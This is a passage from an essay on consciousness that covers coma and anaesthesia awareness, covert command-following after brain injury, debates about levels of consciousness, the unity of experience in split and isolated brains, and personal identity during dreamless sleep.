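The total also leaves out most of the detail. There are 120 possible combinations of the three scores but only 13 totals, and 18 different combinations add up to 9. The scale is still useful, even without a theory of consciousness. A nurse who finds that a patient has dropped from 14 to 9 in an hour knows that something is going wrong in the brain and can call a surgeon.

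### Coma, the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state

After a severe brain injury, doctors distinguish three conditions, which Ping and colleagues define by what the patient does. In a coma, the eyes stay closed, there is no sleep-wake cycle, and the patient doesn't respond to anything. In the vegetative state, the eyes open and the cycle returns. In the minimally conscious state, the patient also shows intermittent but repeated signs of awareness.

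To tell these conditions apart, specialists use a more detailed test, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which scores hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal separately. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, explain that doctors also divide the minimally conscious state into a lower half ("minus"), for patients who follow a moving object with their eyes but never obey a command, and an upper half ("plus"), for those who obey commands or say intelligible words. Patients have emerged from the minimally conscious state when they can use everyday objects properly or answer simple yes/no questions correctly.

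Sleep, anaesthesia and coma are hard to place on a single scale because wakefulness and experience can change separately. A patient who goes from coma into the vegetative state becomes awake but shows no sign that experience has returned. Experience is supposed to return at the next stage of recovery. Dreamers have experiences without being awake, so they have no obvious place on the scale.

### How coma differs from sleep

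Sleep differs from coma most obviously in that a sleeper can be woken. During non-REM sleep, the brain releases less of the chemical messengers that keep the waking cortex active, but a loud noise quickly reverses this. In a coma, shouting and pain don't wake the patient, because an injury, a lack of oxygen or a poison has stopped the source of these messengers or large parts of the cortex from working. Comas seldom last more than a few weeks. Patients who survive either wake up or enter a vegetative state.

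Brain activity also differs between sleep and coma. A sleeper's EEG keeps moving between stages, whereas the EEG of a person in a coma may show slow waves that no sound interrupts, bursts separated by nearly flat stretches, or hardly any activity. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 513 people in a coma about a day after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 83 had a suppressed EEG, with very little activity, which never happens in healthy sleep.

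There are also similarities. Ping and colleagues report that large slow waves appear in N3, under the anaesthetic propofol and in many vegetative patients. In both non-REM sleep and propofol anaesthesia, the 8 to 13 Hz brain rhythm weakens at the back of the head and strengthens at the front. This doesn't happen in REM sleep or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that often causes vivid dreams. So propofol resembles non-REM sleep and ketamine resembles REM sleep, which makes it hard to give "anaesthesia" a single place on a scale.

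If sleep, anaesthesia and coma were levels of one thing, we would expect a good brain measure to rank them in the same order whatever their cause. Ping and colleagues found that individual EEG measures often diverge between conditions. Slow waves appear soon after a person loses consciousness from a rapid injection of propofol. During a slow infusion, people stop responding while a faster rhythm is increasing, and slow waves become dominant only as the dose rises further. Ping and colleagues also point out that some slow waves occur in people who are dreaming and in awake people with cognitive disorders.

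### Awareness under anaesthesia

For many operations, anaesthetists give a drug that paralyses the muscles, so a patient who becomes conscious can't show it. In the 1970s the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall developed the isolated forearm technique to let such a patient respond. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one upper arm until it stops the blood flow, then injects the paralysing drug, which reaches the rest of the body but not that hand. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand.

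*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) describes a trial of this technique in 260 adults at six hospitals, who received the anaesthetics they would have had anyway. Shortly after the breathing tube went in, 12 of them (4.6 per cent) squeezed on command. Five of the 12 squeezed a second time to signal that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

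Linassi and colleagues found a much higher rate when they pooled 22 studies, including the 2017 trial. Of 1,131 patients, 393 (34.8 per cent) responded at some point. Without the 2017 trial, 381 of 871 (44 per cent) did. Many of the older studies were small, and several involved caesarean sections, for which anaesthetists used to keep the dose low to protect the baby. In one of them, 29 of 30 women responded. The 2017 trial's lower rate is a better guide to ordinary surgery, although its patients were tested only around intubation, so later responses may have been missed.

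A squeeze may not show that the patient is having an experience. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* urges caution because patients with a free hand don't move it spontaneously to show that they are awake, as a fully conscious person who felt the surgery probably would. Perhaps these patients are conscious but too drowsy to start a movement, or perhaps some of them are squeezing automatically. When researchers later tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40, 37 responded. The researchers also gave them a nonsense statement to check for automatic squeezing. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the opposite, so some squeezes probably meant nothing. Still, squeezing again to report pain is hard to explain as a reflex, since the patient has to understand what the second squeeze is for.

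The missing memories are less of a problem, because many anaesthetics interfere with memory, as alcohol does. These patients are the clearest examples of people who seem to have experiences and then lose every trace of them, which Locke thought very unlikely. But a drug disrupted their memory, so they don't show how often ordinary sleepers forget their experiences.

Anaesthetists often watch a monitor that turns the EEG from the patient's forehead into a number between 0 and 100, and aim for 40 to 60. In the 2017 trial, the average after intubation was 52 for patients who squeezed and 43 for those who didn't. The two groups overlapped a lot, and both averages were within the recommended range. Linassi and colleagues mention an experiment in which the number fell below 50 in volunteers who were wide awake but paralysed. *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during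 general anesthesia* describes a few patients who squeezed a hand although their EEG showed the pattern of adequate anaesthesia. It suggests this may be because the electrodes, which are placed on the forehead because it has no hair, record only the front of the brain. If Siclari and colleagues are right about the hot zone, the back of the brain matters more.

Unresponsive volunteers who aren't having surgery often have experiences too, as Scheinin and colleagues found, though nearly always of something other than their surroundings. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports that, among the unresponsive volunteers who could be interviewed, 4 of 11 described such an experience after propofol, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine. For each drug, concentrations didn't differ significantly between the volunteers who still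 responded and those who didn't, so dose alone doesn't determine whether a person responds.

Researchers' conclusions about the brain depend on which of these conditions they call unconsciousness. In *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness*, Akeju, Loggia and colleagues (2014) counted volunteers as unconscious when their eyes stayed closed after a spoken request to open them. They found weaker links between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses, and concluded that losing those links is enough to cause unconsciousness. But in the later experiment, 15 of 18 people who had stopped responding on the same drug described experiences. The weaker links may therefore explain why people lose touch with their surroundings, as the later researchers interpreted reduced activity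 in the thalamus.

### Covert awareness after brain injury

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts how they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her home. Blood flow increased in different parts of her brain for the two tasks, much as it did in healthy volunteers. By every bedside test she was unconscious, but she seemed to have heard the instructions, understood them and decided to cooperate.

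According to Scientific American's *Do Brain Scans of Comatose Patients Reveal a Conscious State?*, the psychologist Daniel Greenberg objected that the last word of each instruction, which named the thing to imagine, might have triggered the activity without consciousness. Owen's group then scanned 54 patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* reports that five could change their brain activity on request. Further bedside tests found some sign of awareness in three of the five and none in the other two.

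One of the five could also answer questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and his house for "no", although doctors couldn't communicate with him in any other way. Greenberg's explanation doesn't account for his answers, because a patient hears the same words whether the true answer is yes or no. It is logically possible that this patient answered without experiencing anything, much as DB guessed letters without being aware of them. But DB guessed only because researchers pressed him to, and he could say that he saw nothing.

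In the largest study so far, Bodien and colleagues pooled results from 353 patients at six centres. At the bedside, 241 gave no visible response to commands. When asked to do things such as imagine opening and closing a hand, 60 of the 241 (25 per cent) showed a response on a brain scan, an EEG or both. The proportion ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which had different patients and used different tests.

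The other 112 patients visibly obeyed commands, yet only 43 of them (38 per cent) passed a brain test. The tests are demanding because patients have to keep up a mental task for minutes. If the tests also detected 38 per cent of the people who could follow commands but couldn't move, and never gave a false alarm, then about 65 per cent of the 241 could follow commands. If they gave a false alarm for 20 per cent of the people who couldn't follow commands, the figure would fall to about 27 per cent, and with a false alarm rate of 25 per cent, it might be zero. These estimates are rough, because patients who can't move may differ from those who can in other ways.

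So the false alarm rate matters a great deal, and Gorenshtein and colleagues published estimates of it in November 2026. They rebuilt ten published methods for finding covert responses in an EEG and ran them on the recordings of 974 patients to whom nobody had given a command, so every positive result was wrong. Seven methods each gave a positive result for at most 6.9 per cent of patients. The other three gave one for 13.8, 22.2 and 23.3 per cent, with similar rates in 730 new patients. Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. With one of the three methods, 14 per cent of patients had a positive result after one run and 63 per cent had at least one after seven.

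The method with the highest false alarm rate compares the strength of the EEG at different frequencies during commands and during rest. Some centres in Bodien and colleagues' study also compared the strength of frequencies, so some of their 60 patients may be false alarms. Scans and EEGs in that study agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, which is another reason for doubt, although day-to-day changes in patients' awareness could explain some of the disagreement. These doubts don't show that covert awareness is rare or undetectable. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected a statistical error in the frequency method, its false alarm rate in the new patients fell from 22.9 to 0.8 per cent. The corrected version still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients were alternating between imagining a movement and resting.

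A negative result is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. Up to 30 per cent of healthy volunteers failed these tests in earlier studies, and a patient who felt pain and heard voices but could no longer understand a sentence would fail every time.

### Two arguments against levels

In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Owen and the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy argue that consciousness doesn't have levels, because having a point of view doesn't come in degrees. Hohwy said in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), "You're always either conscious or not conscious". What varies is how much a person is conscious of and what they can do with it.

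McKilliam explains the point by comparing consciousness with colour. When we call one shirt more colourful than another, we mean that it is brighter or more saturated. A drab grey-brown shirt still has a colour just as much as a scarlet one. In the same way, a sleepy person with one dull sensation has an experience just as much as a snorkeller above a coral reef.

This argument doesn't require a sharp boundary between being conscious and not, so Schwitzgebel could be right that there are borderline cases. It can be briefly unclear whether someone stepping through a doorway is in the room, but everyone well inside the room is equally in it.

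Their other argument is that some conditions can't be ranked. A REM dreamer may see a vivid landscape and feel terror, but she is cut off from her surroundings and can't reason properly or choose what to attend to. A lightly sedated man may have only dull, patchy experiences, yet he hears a nurse's question and answers it. Suppose we score the richness of their experience and their ability to use it out of ten, and give the dreamer 8 and 2 and the sedated man 4 and 5. With equal weights, the dreamer ranks higher, with an average of 5 against 4.5. If ability counts double, the sedated man ranks higher, with 4.7 against 4. No fact about the two people determines which weights are right.

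Bayne and colleagues propose describing people along several dimensions instead of one. McKilliam sorts these into three groups: which contents a person can experience and how clearly, how well they can direct their attention, and how many other abilities, such as speech, memory and planning, can use what they experience. An alert person scores higher than a sedated one on every dimension, so it is harmless to call her more conscious, as long as we don't expect to be able to rank every case.

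Peter Fazekas and Morten Overgaard replied later that year that a multidimensional account leaves room for degrees of consciousness. A person may see a face clearly or only glimpse it, and Fazekas and Overgaard take this to be a difference in how aware the person is of the face, separate from how rich the brain's representation of it is. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen answered in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016). The two sides disagree about whether awareness of a particular thing comes in degrees.

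Fazekas and Overgaard are right that several dimensions don't rule out a single scale. We can rank suitcases by volume, which is a sensible way to combine length, width and depth because it tells us how much a suitcase holds. The coma scale has no comparable basis for combining its dimensions. Tononi's theory would provide one if it is true, since the amount of integrated information in a brain is a single number.

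Degrees of awareness of a face also don't give us levels of consciousness for whole people, as McKilliam points out. A volunteer who barely sees a briefly flashed picture is still wide awake. One proposal, to rank people by their clearest experience, would make a vegetative patient with a single, perfectly clear pain as conscious as someone who is wide awake. Doctors seem to be combining elements of both views. *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients* describes a shift over two decades from categories of behaviour towards a framework that is both graded and multidimensional.

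### Global states as sets of capacities

Dreaming, alert wakefulness and coma are global states, meaning a creature's overall condition. McKilliam thinks we can't define them by what it is like to be in them. Snorkelling over a reef and queuing at a government office feel completely different, yet a person is alert and awake during both. People also sometimes dream that they have woken up and can't tell the experience apart from really waking.

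Perhaps, then, each state has its own feeling, which would remain without any particular contents. White dreams, whose content is missing, might seem to be evidence for this. McKilliam answers that anything left without the contents would probably be a bare sense of presence, which would be the same in every state and so couldn't distinguish dreaming from waking.

He concludes that a global state consists of the consciousness-related capacities a creature has available at the time, and isn't itself an experience. By these he means capacities that we can't describe without mentioning consciousness, such as the capacity to experience colour, to report an experience or to focus attention on one. Breathing doesn't count, because we can explain what breathing is without mentioning experience, even though nobody stays conscious for long without it. Having a capacity is also different from using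 it, so someone can be able to feel pain without being in pain, and a woman who is awake can speak even while she is silent.

A capacity can be unavailable without being lost. McKilliam can't bake cookies in his sleep, but we would still say that he knows how to, which we wouldn't say of a baby. In his terms, sleep takes the capacity "off-line".

This account explains why the coma scale is useful despite its flaws. Doctors have to prompt a patient to use her capacities to learn which ones she has available, and the scale is a rough way of doing that. The perturbational complexity index measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse, so it prompts the brain directly and doesn't need the patient to move. The account also fits what doctors are trying to achieve. McKilliam imagines a treatment that restored a patient's full range of experiences but left her unable to direct her attention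 or act on anything, and says nobody would be entirely satisfied with it.

If a woman in N3 sleep has no experience, her capacity for experience may be unavailable, or it may be available but unused. Her reports can't distinguish the two possibilities, because she would report no experience in either case. McKilliam allows that someone could have many capacities available and no experience, though he doesn't claim that this ever happens.

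### "Consciousness is suspended in coma"

On the levels view, this sentence means the patient is at or near the bottom of the scale. If the scale is the Glasgow Coma Scale, the sentence is true of any patient who scores low enough, which would include the man with locked-in syndrome. Researchers who define unconsciousness as a failure to respond, as Akeju and colleagues did, would have to accept the same result.

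For Bayne and colleagues, the sentence means that the patient has no experience at all, so a single faint pain would make it false. It can't also mean that he is a little less conscious than a patient under propofol, because they don't think consciousness comes in amounts that can be compared. Fazekas and Overgaard could say that he was only very weakly aware of the pain, and that "suspended" was nearly true.

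McKilliam would take the claim that a coma patient's consciousness is suspended to mean that his consciousness-related capacities are all off-line. If so, he has no experiences, because having an experience requires the capacity to have one. But doctors can't establish this from his behaviour, which shows only the capacities that affect his movements. "Suspended" also implies that the capacities could come back, as they do in a man who wakes after ten days. If brain damage has destroyed them, they are lost rather than suspended, and on the second day of the coma doctors often can't tell which has happened.

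A dreamless sleeper and a person in a coma may then have the same capacities available, namely none. Ping and colleagues also place both at the bottom of all three of their dimensions (wakefulness, awareness of the surroundings, and internal awareness such as dreaming). But a shout will restore all of the sleeper's capacities and none of the other person's. To distinguish the two, McKilliam would have to add to his list the capacity to regain the others when somebody calls. This capacity would pass his own test, because we can't describe it without mentioning consciousness.

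## If some experience remains, is there one subject who has it?

Some parts of a brain can be asleep while others are awake. An active patch of cortex might support a flash of colour or a twinge of fear without help from the rest of the brain. If nothing brought a sleeping woman's experiences together into a single point of view, then in one good sense she wouldn't be conscious, although experience was still occurring in her. Doctors and sleep researchers who ask whether someone is conscious usually assume that the whole person either has experience or lacks it, which leaves out this possibility.

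Even if a sleeper isn't conscious as one unified subject, there could still be experience in her, just as two violinists can go on practising after their orchestra stops playing. To conclude that there is none, we would also have to assume that any experience in a human being is part of that person's one unified consciousness.

### What unifies experiences

You may be seeing this page, hearing traffic and feeling slightly hungry, all together. Your neighbour may be hungry too, but nobody experiences her hunger together with your hearing the traffic. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, say that two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both at once. They compare this to the relation between parts and a whole, so seeing the page and hearing the traffic are unified because a larger experience, seeing the page while hearing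 the traffic, includes both.

In *Phenomenal Unity*, Barry Dainton (2008) argues that a basic relation he calls co-consciousness unifies our experiences at a given time. It holds between experiences that occur together, and he thinks nobody can analyse it further. *Co-consciousness*, a review of an earlier book of his, gives the example of feeling a pain in one's foot while listening to music. Dainton thinks the link between the pain and the music creates the larger experience, whereas Bayne and Chalmers think the larger experience unifies the pain and the music.

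People can have unified experiences that they can't report together. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people twelve letters, in three rows of four, for a quarter of a second. When asked to report all twelve, they managed 4.5 on average. When a tone after the flash told them which row to report, they managed 3.3 of its four letters, whichever row it was. About ten of the twelve letters must therefore have been available just after the flash, though people couldn't report them all together. Bayne and Chalmers take this to show that access to information can be disunified, and see no reason to think that people's experience of the grid wasn't unified. During sleep, slow waves may stop parts of the cortex from sharing information, but that alone wouldn't show that any experiences in those parts are not unified.

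Bayne and Chalmers think it plausible, though not certain, that all of a subject's experiences at any one time must be unified. This could be the missing premise about sleepers, depending on what "subject" means. *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) argues that their claim is too vague without a definition of "subject", and that every plausible definition makes it trivially true. For example, if a subject is just a set of unified experiences, the claim is true by definition, and a sleeping woman could contain several subjects. Bayne has proposed that "subject" means a human being, which the paper rejects. On Bayne's definition, the claim would rule out separate fragments of experience in the woman's brain. But evidence of such fragments would also refute the claim, so we can't use the claim to show that the fragments don't exist.

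### Losing the sense of self

Some people report dreams in which they had no body, or states of sleep in which even the feeling of being someone disappeared. These reports describe what the experience contained, not who had it, so they don't show that it had no subject. Just as a photographer can take a picture without appearing in it, a person could have an experience with no sense of "me" in it.

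*Consciousness Without Content* (Srinivasan, 2020) reports a doubt raised by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger about such states. If people have no sense of self or time, how can they remember being in one, or how long it lasted? Perhaps they regain the sense of "I" on waking and add it to the memory, as the Advaita philosophers believed. Or perhaps they had a faint sense of self all along and didn't notice it.

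A person could also feel strongly that she is one self even if her experiences were divided, because each part might seem complete from within. So the sense of self does not reliably show how many subjects there are.

### Does every experience need a subject?

In *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, the philosopher Galen Strawson thinks it obvious that there can't be an experience without a subject. Any experience is like something, and it must be like that for someone or something. If there could be intense pain that nobody felt, he says, there would be no point in stopping it, because nobody would be suffering.

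For Strawson, the subject of an experience need not be a person with a name and a history. "Subject" can mean a whole human being, which he calls the thick use, or an inner self. Either of these could last through a dreamless night. Strawson is more interested in what he calls thin subjects, which exist only while there is experience. He guesses that a human thin subject lasts three seconds at most, so an ordinary waking day involves a great many. If two separate experiences briefly overlap in one brain, there are two thin subjects at that moment, and neither is aware that there are two.

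So if one patch of a sleeping woman's brain supported two seconds of fear, the fear would have a subject, but that subject would last only as long as the fear. Whether the woman was afraid would depend on what we meant by "the woman". The fear would have occurred in the whole human being, but if she was also having a separate dream at the time, the thin subject of that dream wouldn't have felt it.

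David Hume reported in 1739 that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a self that had them. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions. *Unity and Objectivity* (1994) describes a modern relative of this view, held by Derek Parfit. Parfit held that, in the divided minds he discussed, we can't explain why some experiences are unified by saying that a single subject has them. He thought experiences can simply be co-conscious, and that this fact needs no deep explanation.

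Srinivasan writes that the Buddhist Yogācāra school believed in a "store consciousness" that is always present and has no "I" in it. A separate ego consciousness adds the "I". On this view, a dreamless sleeper could still be conscious without any sense that her experience was hers. But some interpreters think store consciousness is an unconscious basis for experience, in which case it isn't an example of experience without a self.

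These views may conflict with Strawson's less than they seem to. Hume was looking for something that owns experiences and outlasts them, and a thin subject does neither. Strawson considers whether an experience, its subject and its content might be a single thing. Anyone who disagrees with him would have to say that a pain can occur without hurting anyone or anything, even a subject that lasts only two seconds, and it is hard to see what would then make it a pain.

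A stricter idea of a subject could rule out fragments of experience. Closer To Truth's *Mitchell and Jennings's Consciousness Needs a Subject* summarises a 2025 argument that being a subject depends on relations, including those between the subject and the world, between levels of processing within the subject, and between its past and future selves. A patch of cortex that woke for two seconds in a sleeping brain would have few of these relations. But dreamers have experiences while mostly cut off from the world, so contact with the world at the time can't be essential.

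### Brains that come apart

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the cortex. If researchers show such a patient a cat on the left and a dog on the right, she says she sees only a dog, because the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, receives the right side of the scene. But her left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, may slowly write "CAT". Some philosophers conclude that she is two subjects, and others that she is one subject with two streams of experience. Michael Lockwood suggested that the cat and the dog might each be unified with a background mood but not with each other. *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* quotes Thomas Nagel's view that the idea of a single subject "is in difficulties" here. Bayne and Chalmers reply that she may have one unified experience of both animals but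 be unable to report them together, as with Sperling's letters. If she has two streams, her spoken reports describe only one of them, and a woken sleeper who reports experiencing "nothing" might similarly be right about one part of her brain and wrong about another.

Both halves of a split brain are still connected to the senses and the muscles. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini consider brain tissue without those connections. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that the senses can't influence and the body can't express. One possible example is half a brain after hemispherotomy, another operation for severe epilepsy, usually in children. The surgeon cuts the damaged hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient is clearly conscious but can report this only through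 the other hemisphere. If the isolated hemisphere were conscious too, the patient would have no way of knowing. Bayne, Seth and Massimini leave open whether there would then be two subjects or one subject with two streams. They also ask whether temporary islands could form in a sleeping brain.

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such an island. They compared waking EEGs from ten children before and after surgery. The surgeons had isolated a whole hemisphere in seven children and most of the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Slow activity over the isolated cortex had increased in all ten, and it was still there between seven months and nearly three years after surgery.

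The researchers then measured how steeply the strength of the EEG fell from low frequencies to high ones, a drop that is steeper in deep sleep than in waking. They compared the results with those of 44 children without neurological problems. The connected side resembled waking, and the isolated cortex fell between N2 and N3 sleep. But the isolated cortex had no spindles, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of normal sleep. Colombo and colleagues cautiously conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced.

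But the conclusion depends on what we believe about sleep. If a brain in N3 can have experiences, a piece of cortex that looks as if it is in N3 might have them too. People in Wong and colleagues' database described an experience about half the times they were woken from N3. So the isolated cortex can't provide independent evidence that N3 sleepers are unconscious.

The study is more useful for showing what makes cortex behave as if it were asleep. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links with the other side, but its slow activity didn't increase significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the increase in the isolated cortex mainly to the loss of input from deeper structures such as the thalamus. A sleeper's cortex keeps those connections, so a small part of it could wake up in a way that isolated cortex can't. During episodes such as sleepwalking, electrodes inside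 the skull have detected local waking-like activity that scalp electrodes largely missed, so the scalp recordings in this study might also have missed an active patch.

Another study found activity that looks more like waking. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy. They looked at the default-mode network, a set of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together and increases when people daydream or remember. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres were undamaged enough to analyse, but in these the regions' activity still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. In two patients also scanned before surgery, the single network had become two, one in each hemisphere.

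Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can also survive in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) had reported a similar pattern in two children and interpreted it as a lower level of consciousness, not as a hidden stream of thought.

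The perturbational complexity index might be a better test, although Bayne, Seth and Massimini warn that stimulating a brain prone to seizures could be risky. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, also question whether such a measure would detect awareness in an island or only complex activity. Researchers have validated these measures in whole people and animals, not in islands.

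None of these studies shows that a sleeping brain contains fragments of experience. Experiments on animals suggest that very small isolated pieces of cortex are poor candidates for having experience. Pieces measuring 10 by 6 millimetres produced bursts of activity only every 10 to 30 seconds, whereas pieces measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second. But those pieces had lost all their connections to the rest of the brain, so we can't infer from them how small an active patch in an intact brain could be and still have experience.

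### How many subjects?

Suppose a woman in N3 sleep has two active patches of cortex. At 1.00 they are in close contact, and she is afraid of a face. Slow waves increasingly interrupt the signals between them, and by 1.10 one patch supports an image of a face without fear, while the other supports fear without a face. How many subjects are there at 1.05?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, define a conscious subject as a set of experiences that are all unified with one another and with nothing else. There is then one subject at 1.00 and two at 1.10, but they would say that the number at 1.05 may be indeterminate, neither definitely one nor definitely two. Or it might be definite but intermediate, and describing it may take something more complicated than a single number.

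Their main reason is that the processes on which most theories base consciousness can overlap and come in degrees. On global workspace theory, for instance, the brain might broadcast one piece of information to all its systems, another to 85 per cent of them, and a third to only a few. They borrow a thought experiment from Luke Roelofs in which someone joins two conscious brains, one nerve connection at a time, until they form a single mind. If there are two subjects at the start and one at the end, either a single connection turns two subjects into one or the number of subjects changes gradually. They find it hard to believe that one connection could make that much difference. The woman's two patches go through the same process in reverse.

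They argue similarly about the change from no subject to one. If it can be indeterminate whether any experience is occurring, as Schwitzgebel argues about falling asleep, it can be indeterminate whether there is a subject. It might also make sense to speak of a fraction of a subject. If a workspace of size 1,000 gave no subject, a workspace of size 2,000 gave exactly one, and everything in between was definitely intermediate, a workspace of size 1,500 might count as half a subject, though they admit that such numbers may suggest too much precision.

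Someone who has fewer experiences is still a whole subject. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a man who is tasting cake, feeling the warmth of his tea and remembering his childhood. If the taste and the warmth disappear, he is one whole subject with one experience, rather than a third of a subject. By the same reasoning, a sleeper whose only experience is a faint sense of being alive is a whole subject. She could be a fraction of one only if it were less than fully true that she was having that experience.

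Integrated information theory, by contrast, always gives a whole number of subjects. When systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Suppose the woman's two patches have 9 units each and the system they form together has 10. Then there is one subject, and she is afraid of the face. If slow waves reduce the combined system to 8.9 units while each patch stays at 9, there are suddenly two subjects.

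Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that tiny differences in structure could then make huge differences in the number of subjects. A defender could reply that sudden changes are normal when the question is which of two things is greater. One runner may gain on another gradually, but she still takes the lead at a particular moment. That is a good reply if consciousness depends on which system has the most integrated information, but it gives no reason to think it does.

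Oddly, the theory also implies that breaking up the cortex in deep sleep needn't reduce the number of subjects to zero, because even a small system has some experience if it has some integrated information. A woman in N3 might contain hundreds of subjects, each with almost no experience, though the subject who fell asleep would still be gone.

### Must subjects be countable?

Many people find it inconceivable that the number of subjects could be anything but whole. If we try to imagine the face and the fear as only half together, we probably imagine seeing the face with a vague fear in the background, which is still one unified experience with a weak fear in it. If we weaken the link further, we eventually imagine two separate experiences, and we never seem to imagine anything in between.

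Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that the test is unfair because it asks us to imagine, in one unified act, experiences that aren't fully unified. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about borderline consciousness. Reports of sleep have a similar problem. If the woman wakes and remembers both the face and the fear, she remembers them together, so she may think she was afraid of the face even if no subject experienced the two together while she slept.

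Someone could try to keep the number of subjects whole by allowing subjects to overlap. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two members but are definitely two sets, and two subjects might share experiences in the same way. But a sleeper might have a million experiences, all unified except that a green dot on her left isn't unified with a red dot on her right. Strict counting would make her two subjects, although in practice she would be almost exactly like one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think this is the wrong result. Allowing overlap also doesn't help with the passage from no subject to one, where there may be no definite experiences to put into sets.

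They acknowledge a more technical objection to indeterminate unity. If nothing at the most basic level of reality is vague, and the unity of experience belongs to that level, then it can't be vague whether two experiences are unified. Dainton treats co-consciousness as primitive, but that doesn't place unity at the most basic level, because a relation can be impossible to define in simpler terms and still depend on something else, such as how parts of the brain interact. If unity depends on the brain in that way, the objection fails. If it doesn't, slow waves might disrupt communication between the woman's two patches without dividing her experience.

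## Does a person go on existing while nothing is experienced?

Suppose a sleeping woman has no experience of any kind, not even fragments, between 1.00 and 2.00. If a mind is a bundle of perceptions, as Hume thought, hers is empty at 1.30. Hume accepted this consequence, writing that when sound sleep removes his perceptions, he is insensible of himself and "may truly be said not to exist". Mattey explains in a commentary that the death of the body makes this annihilation permanent. On this view, the sleeper differs from a dead woman only in that her perceptions will start again. Hume could accept this calmly because he thought the identity we attribute to a mind over time was a fiction.

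Locke had raised a different puzzle about sleep, imagining that Socrates's soul has thoughts, pleasures and pains at night of which the waking Socrates knows nothing. He concluded that Socrates asleep and Socrates awake would then be two persons, since the waking one would care no more about the sleeper's happiness than about a stranger's in the Indies. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay* in 1694, Locke extended the point to justice, arguing that punishing the waking Socrates for what the sleeping Socrates thought would be like punishing a man for something his twin did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* explains that Locke distinguishes the man from the person, so the man who wakes up is the same man who fell asleep but may not be the same person.

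Locke's sleeping Socrates has experiences that he can't recall in the morning. A sleeper with no experiences is an easier case for Locke. If a woman wakes and remembers the previous evening, she shares a consciousness with the woman who went to bed, and so is the same person. But this doesn't settle what exists at 1.30, while she is experiencing nothing. There is a living woman in the bed, and Locke's theory doesn't make it clear whether there is also a person.

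### Following the stream of experience

Some recent philosophers agree with Locke that consciousness makes us the same people over time, but they mean experience itself, not memory. *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* (Dainton and Bayne, 2005) starts from a puzzle by Bernard Williams, which is retold in *The Phenomenal Continuity Criterion of Personal Identity is Unwarranted* (Erdenk, 2015). In the puzzle, the authorities are going to torture you, but first a machine will replace your memories and beliefs with copies of somebody else's. It will restore yours afterwards. Most people would dread the pain just as much.

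To find out why, Dainton and Bayne imagine another machine, which can divert a stream of experience from one brain to another while leaving memories and character where they are. Gottlieb (2021) describes two of their cases in *Persistence Without Personhood*. If the machines move both your psychology and your stream into Smith's brain, Dainton and Bayne think you go too, although your body stays behind. If only your psychology moves, and your stream continues in your own brain with Smith's memories, they think you stay, because you go wherever your stream goes.

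A stream in this sense is a chain of short, overlapping experiences. You hear the end of a word together with its beginning, but you don't experience your supper together with your breakfast. A long series of these overlapping experiences connects the two meals, and it normally runs unbroken through about 16 hours of waking.

Labukt (2023), in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity*, adds a case in which experience also seems necessary for survival. Suppose you permanently lost all capacity for experience but went on walking, talking and working so normally that nobody noticed. Dainton and Bayne suspect that many people would see this loss in much the same way as imminent death, and Labukt shares that reaction.

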